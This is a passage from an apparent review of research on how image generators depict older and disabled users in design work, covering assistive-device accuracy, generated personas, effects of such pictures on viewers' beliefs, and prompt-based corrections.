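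The researchers first held online workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom and asked each to bring a sighted partner. The participants used written descriptions to discuss generated images and real photographs of each device, including whether a blind person could use the device and whether a viewer might mistake it for something else. The researchers turned the points of agreement into checklists and left out disputed ones, such as whether a guide cane could have red tape.

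| Device | What an acceptable picture must show | What it must not show |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | A straight stick about five feet long, with white sections and a tip | A curved handle, a wooden walking stick or candy-cane stripes |
| Braille notetaker | A thin rectangular box with raised braille, correctly arranged dots and a usable keyboard | A laptop or calculator with a screen, a typewriter, or pen and paper |

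A member of the research team then applied the checklists to 50 new images of each device from five generators, including GPT Image 1 and DALL-E 3. Only 40% of the guide canes and 8% of the braille notetakers met every requirement. The standard is strict because a single fault fails an image, but most requirements concern whether the device would work. An error in the braille, for example, makes a notetaker useless to the person holding it.

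GPT-4o was not a reliable substitute for the human check. Given the same checklist, it accepted 20% of the notetakers, while the human check accepted 8%. Its answers on whether the braille dots formed valid cells matched the human annotator's only 39% of the time. When the researchers had GPT-4o write its own checklist for a notetaker, the checklist required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user can't see. A design team that used a language model to review its pictures could therefore approve an unusable device.

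The prompts named only the device, so the results don't show whether the generators can correctly draw someone holding a cane. A picture of someone using a device adds a hand, a posture and a task, and the generator can get any of these wrong too. Johnson and colleagues leave more complex scenes to future work.

### Should a prompt about frailty show frailty?

One objection to much of this evidence is that the generators drew what the prompt requested. A picture for "frail older adult" ought to show a frail person. Designers also need to see stiff fingers, walking frames and tiredness if the product has to work for people who have them. If every person with dementia looked cheerful and athletic, the pictures would hide the difficulties that a pill dispenser for them should solve.

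The objection holds for some of the findings. Putland and colleagues treat the predominance of old people in their dementia images as a stereotype, but they also report that people whose symptoms began before 65 account for at most 9% of diagnoses worldwide. At that rate, at most about a dozen of 130 images with people should show someone that young, so a set made up almost entirely of older people is close to accurate.

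The objection fails in other cases. Illness doesn't explain why a person is drawn against a blank background, and "disabled" doesn't usually mean having a mobility impairment. The objection also doesn't excuse an image of a braille notetaker without readable braille, because the generator has failed to draw what the prompt named.

Sadness is the hardest feature to judge for accuracy. In the dementia study, prompts that mentioned the illness produced far more negative faces than the control prompts did. But the study can't establish whether 34% is too many without data on how often people with dementia look unhappy in ordinary portraits. Osinga and colleagues did not compare their images with real people and make no claim about how representative they are.

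Wiegand, Jung and colleagues compared generated images of patients with real-world data on who has each disease, though they didn't compare mood. They generated 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases, using Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney, and twelve raters recorded each patient's apparent sex, age, weight and ethnicity. The images often didn't match the patients' actual demographics, and they showed white people and people of normal weight too often. Illness can't explain these errors, because the comparison was with people who have the same diseases.

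| Study | What the pictures were compared with | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Osinga and colleagues | Portraits of "a person" and of "an older person" | Changes due to dementia, separate from those due to age |
| Lichtenberg and colleagues | The same prompts without a disability | What each word for a disability adds |
| Tian and colleagues | Pictures of other disabilities | Whether mental illness looks gloomier than physical disability |
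| Martens and colleagues | The same prompts a year earlier | Change over time |
| Putland and colleagues | Earlier research on published pictures | Resemblance to existing stereotypes |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Real-world data on patients | Whether age, sex, weight and ethnicity fit the disease |

Tian and colleagues accept that some negativity may be accurate for mental illness but argue that dark rooms and isolation go beyond it. The distinction is reasonable, since a dark room is not a symptom. But they had no pictures of "a person" with no condition mentioned, so they can't tell how much of the darkness the generators would have added anyway.

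A viewer can't see memory loss or anxiety, so a picture can only signal it through something else, such as a lowered head or an empty room. Prompt writers face the same problem. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users wanted the people in their pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them to reproduce stereotypes. Cognitive disabilities are the most common kind among US adults, at 13.8%, but Lichtenberg and colleagues left them out of their study because they are harder to see. Their results therefore don't cover the users of many memory aids and medication reminders.

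Osinga and colleagues recommend describing someone as an older adult instead of mentioning dementia where possible. This would avoid many of the distressed faces, but a team designing for people with dementia would no longer have a picture of its users. Replacing all the gloomy pictures with cheerful ones would cause a different problem, because images of people "living well" with dementia can ignore suffering and exclude those in its late stages. Putland and colleagues point this out in their first study and call for a range of pictures that includes both kinds. For a pill dispenser, that range could include someone filling it without help on a good day and someone who has opened the same compartment twice.

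## What is known about generated pictures of users in design work itself?

Audits show what image generators draw, but not whether a design team ignores a picture, corrects it or builds a product around it. Most studies of generated users in design work are about written personas rather than pictures.

Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, reviewed 81 articles from 2022 to 2025. In 37 of them, the researchers did not clearly explain how they had evaluated their personas. Seventeen of the other 44 assessed the written description, for example whether it was credible, and 16 assessed the persona's behavior, for example whether it made the same choices as real consumers. Only seven assessed outcomes, a category that includes effects on design decisions but also how easy a persona tool is to use and how much students learn from it. In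 53 of the 81 articles, neither the people the personas represented nor the personas' intended users gave direct feedback during development.

### Does a portrait change how people rate a persona?

For an experiment in *Picturing the fictitious person*, Salminen, Santos and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write three personas with addictions: Sarah, a 31-year-old real estate agent who shopped online compulsively; John, a 45-year-old banker who gambled; and Harry, a 47-year-old veteran who drank. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney each generated portraits of all three from short extracts of their descriptions.

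The researchers recruited 216 people from an online pool. Each person saw three personas in random order: one without a picture, one with a DALL-E 2 picture and one with a Midjourney picture. None of them knew that AI had made the pictures. They imagined that they had to make a YouTube video to help the persona overcome the addiction, then rated each persona on eleven qualities, including credibility, empathy, stereotyping and their own willingness to use the persona.

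The pictures made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven ratings. Credibility was about 6 out of 7 with or without a portrait. Participants did respond differently to different personas, rating their compassion for Sarah 1.39 points lower than for Harry. The researchers suggest that gender plays a part, but John, who is also a man, scored 1.08 points lower than Harry. The three personas also had different jobs, addictions and life stories, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

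This study doesn't show that portraits are harmless. Every image prompt stated the persona's age, so the generator didn't have to choose one, whereas with the medication reminder, only the picture would give the user an age. No persona was older than 47. The sample was just large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small one. Nobody made the video, so the study measured opinions of the persona, not any work based on it.

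When a persona had no picture, older participants felt less similar to it and were less willing to use it. Both ratings fell by an estimated 0.025 points per year of age, or about one point on the seven-point scale between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. The personas were aged 31 to 47, so they may have seemed less relevant to older people, though their addictions could also have mattered.

An earlier study compared generated portraits with real photographs. Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Using artificially generated pictures in customer-facing systems*, generated 1,000 faces with a method that predates DALL-E and Midjourney and collected 6,812 judgments of them online. Raters considered 90% of the faces medium quality or better. The researchers then showed 496 people persona profiles, some of which used high-quality generated faces. The artificial faces did not lower the scores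 for authenticity, clarity, empathy or willingness to use the persona. This result applies to faces selected for their quality.

A set of generated portraits can leave people out even when each face is convincing, and ratings of single profiles can't reveal this. Salminen also led research on this problem. *Analyzing Demographic Bias in Artificially Generated Facial Pictures*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), warns that software that automatically picks portraits for personas could represent some demographic groups unfairly.

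The closest evidence that portraits of users affect design work comes from a 2022 experiment on mood, which Salminen and colleagues describe in their later paper. People found personas more realistic, and their problems more severe, when the portrait looked unhappy. But when the same people designed something for the personas, an analysis of the wording found more empathy in their designs for the happy ones. This matters for products such as memory aids, because generators so often draw people with dementia as unhappy. However, the experiment didn't vary the persona's age, and empathetic wording in a design doesn't show that the product would work.

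### Personas for a particular place

*Generating user personas with AI*, a case study presented at the Design Research Society's 2024 conference, compared ordinary user research with a method that uses language models and image generators. It created personas for Mexico City, found biases in them, and discussed the risks for design practice and education.

A study from Istanbul gives an example of such a bias. Cinar Balci and Alppay (2025), in *AI-Supported Personas vs. Conventional Personas*, interviewed 24 users of music-streaming apps, aged 22 to 65, and wrote four personas from the interviews. They then gave the transcripts to ChatGPT-4o and asked for four "distinct Turkish personas" with portraits and mood boards, which DALL-E 3 drew.

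The people in the pictures often looked European, and the main sign that they were Turkish was a Turkish flag. The interviews had supplied the personas' habits and frustrations but didn't determine their faces. A team can do proper user research and still get portraits based on the generator's defaults. Like the vintage clothes and worn objects around generated older people, the flag labels a group without showing how its members live.

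Ten product designers with more than five years' experience rated the eight personas from 1 to 7. The table shows the average for each set of four, calculated from the published scores.

| Quality | Conventional personas | AI-supported personas |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5.18 | 5.70 |
| Consistency | 5.53 | 5.88 |
| Relatability | 4.95 | 5.28 |
| Empathy | 4.40 | 4.78 |
| Usefulness | 5.75 | 5.58 |
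| Distinctiveness | 5.23 | 4.95 |
| Engagement | 4.83 | 4.40 |
| Overall impression | 5.33 | 5.25 |

Cinar Balci and Alppay conclude that the conventional personas did better on relatability and empathy, and the AI-supported ones on usefulness and distinctiveness. But on average, the AI-supported personas scored higher on relatability and empathy, and the conventional ones on usefulness and distinctiveness. The conclusion about relatability and empathy depends on a single conventional persona, which scored highest of all eight on both. With ten raters, gaps of half a point or less are weak evidence.

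None of the eight qualities concerned whether the persona looked like the people interviewed, so a persona with the wrong face could score well. In their comments, the designers liked that the generated scenes showed a person's surroundings, routines and possessions. Some preferred illustrations or caricatures to realistic photographs because a drawing can stand for more people. Earlier research that Salminen and colleagues cite suggests that less realistic pictures lead to less stereotyping, but that people also find those personas less credible.

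Newer tools add a portrait to each persona automatically. *Putting a Face to the Issue* (2026) describes PersonaFlow, a system that creates personas for developers of open-source software. It instructs a language model to make the personas diverse and free of stereotypes, then generates a headshot from each one. That instruction applies only to the text, so an image model can still draw nearly everyone young when the text gives no age, as happened with Spennemann's museum curators. In *Personagram*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) connect personas to product images, a list of design features and a prompt box for new concepts. An error in the persona could then carry over into the product concept even if nobody redraws the user.

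### Dining areas for older people who live alone

Designers also generate images of the places where people will use a product. Yang, Lee and Tseng (2026), in *Reimagining the Dining Area for Solitary Agers*, asked 18 interior designers to generate dining areas for people aged 65 or over who live alone in an Asian city. Each designer made 24 images with Google's Nano Banana model in February 2026, 432 in total. The designers had to include four design principles in their prompts, so the study tested careful prompting rather than the generator's defaults.

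Three experts scored the results from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a design partly represented the principle.

| Principle | What the room should do | Average score | Lowest and highest designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional comfort | Feel familiar, calm and secure | 5.91 | 5.33 to 6.33 |
| Community connectivity | Make contact with family and neighbors easy | 5.46 | 5.00 to 6.00 |
| Safety-assured independence | Reduce hazards without taking decisions away from the resident | 5.19 | 4.00 to 6.00 |
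| Ability-adaptive design | Suit the resident as movement or memory changes | 4.31 | 3.33 to 5.33 |

The rooms looked pleasant but were less likely to suit someone whose abilities were changing. One expert objected to a kitchen island because a person with reduced mobility would have to walk around it. Another thought some Japanese-style rooms felt comforting but put the table and the kitchen at unsuitable distances. A team that judged these pictures by atmosphere would choose rooms that the intended resident might struggle to use.

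The three experts often disagreed about which designers had done best. The correlations between pairs of experts ranged from −0.49 to 0.55, and a negative value means that one expert tended to give higher scores where the other gave lower ones. The spread of the comfort scores measures how much the designers' averages differed, so it can't show that the experts agreed, although Yang and colleagues interpret its small size that way. The gap between comfort and adaptability is more reliable. The highest adaptability score any designer got equals the lowest comfort score, so none of the 18 scored higher on adaptability than on comfort.

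The gap has several possible explanations. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's training images included many stylish interiors but few grab bars, non-slip floors or routes wide enough for a wheelchair. They propose comparing prompts that name such equipment with prompts that don't. The designers may also have contributed, since 15 of the 18 had five years' experience or less, and nobody drew rooms without AI for comparison. Still pictures may be part of the problem, because an expert can see warm light in one but can't easily tell an adjustable-height table from a fixed one.

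The abstract describes the experts as specialists in gerontology and design, but the description of the method identifies them as part-time instructors with backgrounds in interior design and architecture. No older person judged the rooms, so the scores show how well the images met the needs that designers expect older people to have.

### Product concepts and the needs behind them

In *Keeping Text-to-Image Generation Aligned With Requirements*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to connect each generated product to a written list of needs. They worked with three groups of students in Taiwan, who designed a shopping trolley, a tableware aid and a device for getting in and out of a car, all for older adults, during a four-week course with one three-hour class a week.

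Each group listed six needs and compared them to assign weights that added up to 1. The trolley group gave the most weight to another way of pushing or pulling the trolley (0.284), the effort of moving it (0.281) and flexible use (0.278). The risk of pinching a finger while folding the trolley received 0.056. The students then scored engineering features by how well the features served the weighted needs, and put the six highest-scoring ones into a prompt for Midjourney 5.1. Each group kept one image and developed it into a detailed drawing and a 3D model.

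The method is meant to make it easy to check how a need led to a picture. In the published trolley example, the prompt doesn't match the group's ranked list of six features. It omits the sixth, a handle with adjustable height, and includes a foot-operated storage mechanism that isn't on the list. Because the students didn't keep successive versions of their prompts, nobody can trace when or why the handle was left out.

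Liu and colleagues identify a more general limit. Midjourney could show shapes, parts and posture, but it couldn't reliably show friction, strength or stability. They advise describing visible features that usually go with these properties, such as larger wheels, a wider wheelbase and a low center of gravity for stability. This makes the picture more useful, but a trolley that looks stable can still tip over. They therefore treat the images as a way to explore arrangements, and say that designers have to check performance later through dimensions, materials and mechanisms.

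Dignity is also easy to overlook. Some older people avoid equipment that looks medical because they fear being labeled. A list of engineering features doesn't cover this concern, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a short phrase to the prompt, such as "avoid medicalized appearance", but they didn't test it. No older person tried any of the three products, and nobody checked whether the trolley could be built safely. The project shows that students can follow the procedure in four weeks, but not that the results meet older people's needs.

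### What researchers have not tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a misleading usage scene changes which requirements a design team writes down, whom it recruits for testing or what it builds. Researchers have measured ratings of personas and experts' opinions of generated concepts, but such measures are only indirect evidence about these decisions.

There are good reasons to expect generated pictures of users to have little effect on design. Many designers treat AI output as a rough draft, and a team that makes medical devices will have sales figures, regulations and colleagues who know the customers. For such a team, a picture of a 30-year-old with a pill box might not influence the design.

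A picture could do the most unnoticed damage by influencing whom a team recruits for testing. Suppose that 40% of people aged 65 or over, and 5% of younger people, can't read the reminder's screen at night. If a team tests it with three older and five younger people, the probability that at least one of them has the problem is 1 − 0.6³ × 0.95⁵, or about 83%. If all eight are younger, it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If a picture of a young user leads the team to choose eight young testers, they will probably miss the fault, and the test will appear to confirm that the product works.

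Pictures of frail-looking users could have a different effect. A picture of a hunched man alone in a dim kitchen might lead the team to use large print and a loud alarm, but also to notify a relative of every missed dose, with no way for the user to cancel the message. The product would then be easier for some users to see and hear, but it would take control away from people who can manage well on their own. Researchers who counted only accessibility features would judge this design a success.

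### An experiment that would test it

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) shows that researchers can run controlled experiments with professional designers. It measured the effect of AI design tools on designers and product managers. Only 2% of the designers were 55 or over, so a similar group would have little personal experience of old age to compare with a generated picture.

For the medication reminder, all participants would receive the same written brief, which would describe the users as adults who live alone and take medicine every day. The researchers would randomly divide the participants into four groups:

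- One group would receive the brief without a picture.
- One would also see someone who looks about 30 using the reminder in a kitchen.
- One would see a frail older man sitting alone, with the reminder out of reach.
- One would see a woman of about 75 refilling it herself.

Each of the three groups with pictures would need at least ten versions of its scene, spread among the participants. Otherwise, an odd expression or an ugly kitchen in one image could produce the whole result. The researchers should supply the scenes, because participants who wrote their own prompts would add their own biases to the model's. *Better Little People Pictures*, which concerns generated figures that represent people in charts, identifies both sources of bias.

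Half of each group would also read one sentence giving the age mix of the expected users, for example that 60% are 65 or over. If the picture of a young user changes decisions only when that sentence is missing, teams can easily prevent the effect by including it.

| Decision | What participants would do | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Write a list for the first version of the product | Items about sight, hearing, grip, memory and helpers; items that take control away from the user |
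| Recruitment | Choose eight testers from forty short profiles | How many are 65 or over, and how many have trouble seeing or gripping |
| Product | Sketch the device and its main screens | Whether older and younger people can fill it, silence it and find out if they missed a dose |

The people who code the requirements must not know which picture a participant saw. For the product measure, the researchers would need to build working prototypes from a sample of the sketches and let people who live alone try them. This is the most expensive part, but only it would show whether a picture affects someone who uses the product. Older testers should also say whether they would want the device in their homes, since a reminder can be easy to use and still insulting.

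The number of participants depends on how much their choices vary. Suppose that the number of older testers chosen has a standard deviation of two people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one person, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 63

That makes 252 participants across the four groups, more than the 216 in the portrait experiment. Professional designers also cost more to recruit than members of an online pool. This sample is enough for one main comparison, between a picture of a young user and no picture, which the researchers should choose in advance. Testing whether the sentence about ages weakens the effect would take many more people.

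Participants might also guess the study's purpose if the user's picture were the only image they saw. The brief should therefore include other pictures, such as ones of the packaging and the charging cable, and the researchers should ask participants afterward what they thought the study was about.

A single laboratory session could overstate the picture's effect, because participants would pay it more attention than a busy design team, which may glance at it once. It could also understate the effect, because a real storyboard can stay on the wall for months, and new team members learn from it who the user is. After the experiment, the researchers could follow some real projects that begin with generated scenes and record at each stage whether the person in the picture is still there, whether anyone has questioned that person's age, and who takes part in the usability test.

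## Do generated pictures change what people believe about a group?

Critics of image generators fear that people who see many skewed pictures of a group will come to hold skewed beliefs about it. Experiments on gender and race support part of this fear, although most used photographs from search engines. No published experiment appears to have shown that generated pictures of older people change what viewers believe about this age group, and none has tested how such pictures affect design decisions.

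The fear depends on four steps, which the table follows for scenes of the medication reminder.

| Step | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People see a skewed set of pictures | Websites and leaflets show only users of about 30 | Audits of what generators draw |
| They take the set as typical | They assume that young people use such devices | Experiments with photographs of people in unfamiliar jobs |
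| Their beliefs shift | They think a 75-year-old wouldn't want one | Experiments on gender, race and the ages of workers, one of them with generated pictures |
| Their conduct changes | A pharmacist doesn't mention the device to older customers | Hiring decisions about invented applicants |

### Taking a set of pictures as typical

Outside audits, readers see a mix of generated pictures and photographs chosen by other people, who sometimes pick a stereotyped picture because it looks closer to what they expected. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) cites an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online, but that total doesn't show how skewed the pictures seen by any one person are.

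Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested whether people infer who typically does a job from photographs. They used four jobs that few Americans know, including lapidary (a cutter of gems) and peruker (a maker of wigs), so that participants would have no firm idea of who does them. Each of the 130 participants saw photographs with nine men for every woman for some jobs and equal numbers for others, roughly the proportions that Google's image search gave for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality, respectively.

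Before seeing the pictures, participants mostly guessed that someone in each job would be a man. They guessed a woman 58% of the time after seeing sets of pictures with equal numbers of men and women, compared with 31% after sets of mostly men. When they then chose between a man and a woman applying for the job, they picked the woman more often for jobs they had seen with equal numbers. The change in who they thought was typical statistically accounted for about 66% of the effect on hiring. That figure is less certain than the others, because participants had already said who was typical when they made the choice and may have wanted to be consistent.

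The sets of mostly men hardly changed participants' guesses, which already favored men. In a follow-up with 137 people, sets that were 70% women also shifted guesses more than sets that were 90% men. A skewed set may therefore do much of its harm by leaving a false belief in place. For example, someone who already thinks gadgets are for the young would keep that belief after seeing fifty pictures of young smartwatch users, but an accurate set might change it.

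How far pictures move a belief should also depend on how firmly the viewer holds it. Suppose someone believes that 30% of smartwatch users are over 60, as firmly as if they knew 20 users and 6 were over 60. If they treat 30 pictures without an older person as 30 more users, their estimate falls to 6 / (20 + 30), or 12%. If they held the belief only as firmly as if it came from 2 users, the estimate would fall to 0.6 / (2 + 30), or about 2%. Experiments with unfamiliar jobs, such as peruker (wigmaker), probably overstate how far pictures would shift beliefs about age, because nearly everyone knows some older people.

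### Generated pictures of financial managers

The most direct evidence about generated pictures concerns race and gender. Glickman and Sharot had Stable Diffusion make portraits of "a financial manager", and 85% showed white men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, they looked at photographs of six people (a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman) and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated portraits, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the choices.

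Participants picked the white man 32.4% of the time before they saw the portraits and 38.2% afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Relative to this group, the portraits raised the share by about seven percentage points, and a follow-up experiment replicated the finding. The share among those who saw the portraits moved about a ninth of the way from 32.4% to the 85% in the portraits.

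Because participants did the same task right before and right after, some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether the effect lasts.

### Lasting effects and beliefs about age

Research on photographs offers a little evidence about how long such effects last. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 US adults searched Google for images of occupations, written descriptions of occupations, or, in a control group, unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

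The image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. The difference was small on average but much larger for some occupations, such as modeling. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), people who had read about models rated the job −0.32, and people who had searched for pictures of them rated it −0.62.

Three days later, the image group still showed more bias than the control group on a reaction-time test of how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and the researchers treat its results as suggestive.

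The closest experiment on age is in a later paper by the same group, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan's *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025). They found that online pictures show women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. They then asked 459 people to estimate the average age of workers in various occupations. Some first searched for a picture of someone in the occupation, and others searched for something unrelated.

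Even without such pictures, participants who thought of an occupation as female estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years. Estimates differed by 5.46 years between participants who uploaded a picture of a woman and those who uploaded one of a man. But participants chose the pictures themselves, so this difference reflects both the effect of the pictures and the beliefs behind the choice.

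A shift of less than a year in the estimated age of a typical chemist is weak evidence that pictures could lead people to believe older people can't use a touchscreen. The evidence that pictures change how people act is weaker still. Participants recommended younger hiring ages for occupations they associated with women, but this is a correlation across 54 occupations.

### Attractive faces and the real people who follow them

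Pictures can also change how people judge someone without changing any belief about a group. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* combines an audit of 27 image generators with a hiring experiment. Human raters scored faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

For the experiment, 570 US adults rated applicants for a customer-service job. After everyone had rated the same four applicants, the researchers divided them at random into three groups of about 190. Each group saw eight applicants with a different kind of picture:

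- ordinary photographs of real people
- retouched versions of the same photographs
- generated faces that earlier raters had found especially attractive

Mixed in with these were twelve applicants with ordinary photographs, identical for all three groups.

Participants who saw the generated faces advanced 72.5% of the twelve candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw only ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight.

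These effects are small, and the researchers picked extreme faces, with an average attractiveness of 5.75 compared with 2.99 for the photographs. The two sets also differed in polish and ethnic mix, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered.

Judgments of real people moved away from the pictures in this experiment, but toward them in the financial-manager experiment. If age works like attractiveness, the implausibly perfect older people that some generators draw could make real older people look worse by comparison. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that flattering pictures of a group lead people to treat its members more kindly.

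### Do viewers discount pictures they know to be generated?

A viewer who knows that a picture is generated has good reason not to treat it as evidence about real people, because it is not a photograph of anyone. If most viewers disregarded such pictures, a label such as "made with AI" would be enough to stop the pictures from affecting beliefs.

Knowing that pictures are generated doesn't seem to stop them from influencing people. Glickman and Sharot told participants that their pictures of financial managers came from Stable Diffusion and explained what it was, but the participants' choices still shifted. In the hiring experiment, the researchers didn't say that some faces were generated, but separate raters had recognized those eight faces as generated in 79% of judgments, so many participants probably noticed too.

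An AI label can even increase influence, at least when the AI gives an answer. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. An earlier group had answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct rate was 50%. A program trained on that group's answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

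New participants gave their own answer, saw an answer from the program or from another person, and could then change theirs. The researchers misled some of them about where the other answer came from. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the other answer differed from theirs.

| Actual source of the other answer | Participants believed it was AI | Participants believed it was a person |
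|---|---|---|
| AI program | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Another person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Participants who knew they were dealing with the program also picked up its bias. Their own first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. Participants who knew they were seeing other people's answers did not shift in this way. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but the experiment completed only one cycle, because nobody trained a new program on the answers of the participants who had become more biased.

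The result may not apply to pictures of people using products. Participants may have deferred to the program because they thought it was better at the task, whereas a picture of a smartwatch user isn't an answer to a question.

Even so, viewers who partly discounted generated pictures would still be influenced by them. In the smartwatch example, someone who gave each generated picture a fifth of the weight of a real user would lower their estimate from 30% to 6 / (20 + 6), or 23%. People may also misjudge how much they discount. In a task with moving dots, participants thought an accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had changed their judgments by the same amount.

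Some viewers distrust generated pictures. In *Perfect faces, imperfect fit*, Sharma and Fatima (2026) warn that using them in health and aged-care campaigns could undermine older Australians' trust. But their article is a commentary, and people can distrust a campaign and still come to believe that older people look the way it shows them.

### How older people see themselves

Older people also see these pictures and may apply the stereotypes to themselves, which researchers call internalized ageism. The BBC's *'Ageing is not a destructive force'* (2026) reports that 93% of 2,000 US adults aged 50 to 80 had experienced some form of everyday ageism. Internalized ageism was the most common form, followed by exposure to ageist messages. AARP's *Attitudes Towards Aging and Ageism* reports that 82% of people in that age range experience everyday ageism regularly.

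*Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* cites earlier research to support the claim that negative media portrayals may harm older people's confidence, health and even life expectancy, and that positive ones improve health. The study measured only the pictures and did not test their effect on people.

Surveys link attitudes toward aging with health, but illness can also make people gloomier about aging. In *Exploring the association between personality and attitudes towards ageing*, Flint, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe perceptions of aging as an influence on health. They surveyed 2,034 people aged 65 or over in the United Kingdom and Canada only once, so their data can't show whether attitudes affected health or the reverse.

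Leaving older people out of pictures may also affect how they feel. In a survey reported by the Centre for Ageing Better, a British charity, one in eight women said that brands and media worsened their negative feelings about aging by using models younger than the women a product is meant for. The survey relied on the women's own explanations and didn't concern generated pictures.

*Modeling the Role of AI Bias on Aging Anxiety* (2025), which deals directly with generative AI, reanalyzed a survey of 1,483 people aged 50 to 90 that had asked about ageism in AI, ageism in their own lives and anxiety about growing older. Respondents' attitudes toward ageism in AI were related to their implicit anxiety about aging, and the ageism they had experienced statistically explained at least part of that link. The analysis found no such pathway for explicit anxiety.

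The questions about ageism came from an unvalidated questionnaire. The analysis is also correlational, so it can't show that ageist AI output makes anyone anxious. Someone who has experienced a lot of ageism may be quicker to notice it in AI.

### Pictures meant to counter the stereotype

If pictures can spread stereotypes, better ones might weaken them. *Reframing Aging Through Images* (2022), a FrameWorks Institute guide based on research with AARP, says that images can help amplify positive changes in attitudes toward aging, and that communicators must always consider them together with the text.

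The Singaporean artist Lim Wenhui is trying to do this with generated images in *Auntieverse*, a project she began in February 2023. In Singapore, "auntie" often suggests someone old and conservative. Lim wanted to show aunties in full control of their lives, and the project's 1,000 images include aunties as fashion icons and astronauts. For *Visualizing ageing*, Chen and Wang (2026) interviewed Lim and five women in Singapore, from their 20s to their 60s, who had browsed the images.

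Three of the five women complained that the aunties looked too old or all alike, and that the exaggerated wrinkles and silver hair might reinforce ageism. The older women were more critical of this portrayal than the younger ones, who liked the bold style.

Viewers also interpreted some scenes in ways Lim did not intend. Lim meant the factory scenes to show a social club where machines do the work and the aunties do yoga, but Chen and Wang had also taken the aunties for workers, and one viewer said, "It feels like a factory, not freedom." Lim showed aunties cooking to celebrate unappreciated housework, but some viewers saw women stuck in old roles. Lim intended the glamour to represent freedom, but other viewers saw a fantasy for people with money.

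Five interviews can't show how common such reactions are, and Chen and Wang didn't measure the women's beliefs about older people before and after they saw the images. Chen and Wang say there is little research on whether AI imagery can counter ageist portrayals.

Some of the confusion came from the generator. Viewers wondered why a Singaporean project contained so much Japanese imagery, and one guessed that AI associates Japan with an ideal old age. The imagery was partly a workaround for the software, as Lim explained that an early version of Midjourney drew clear Asian women's faces only when the prompt included the word "Japanese". Some of it also came from Lim's love of sushi.

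## Can better wording or a changed model correct the picture?

Lim's workaround in *Auntieverse* improved the faces but changed the setting, and designers who add "older" to a prompt run a similar risk. Naming an attribute often works, but tested generators follow a request less reliably when it contradicts their default. Methods that rewrite the prompt or alter its encoded form have made the ages in generated pictures more varied, though not with every generator. Researchers tested these methods mostly on job titles and short general scenes, so it is uncertain how well they work for scenes of people using products.

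### Asking for the opposite of the default

In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well generators follow requests that match or contradict a stereotype. They took stereotypes from two collections of sentence pairs and used a language model to turn each pair into a scene with three prompts. For a scene of someone playing a console game on a couch, the neutral prompt describes "a person", the stereotype prompt "a teenager" and the counter-stereotype prompt "an elderly person".

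The researchers made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, and a vision-language model labeled each as showing the stereotype, its opposite or neither. Neutral prompts produced the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. The table groups the scenes by how often the neutral prompt produced the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that produced the stereotype |
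|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 667 | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| One or two | 398 | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| All three | 765 | 97% | 54% | 31% |

Where the default was strongest, nearly a third of requests for the opposite still produced the stereotype. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it also drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled for "a woman mover". Stable Diffusion 3 followed such requests even less often. In the scenes where its own default was strongest, 38% of requests for the opposite succeeded, compared with 96% of requests for the stereotype.

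Dai and colleagues wanted to study scenes with a default, so they kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes whose neutral pictures leaned toward the stereotype. The 52% therefore doesn't describe scenes in general. Some of that lean was also chance. When they made new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes, 61% leaned toward the stereotype again, compared with 9% of 300 rejected ones. The difference between the two kinds of request is more reliable, because it was just as large in the new pictures and also appeared when a second model did the labeling.

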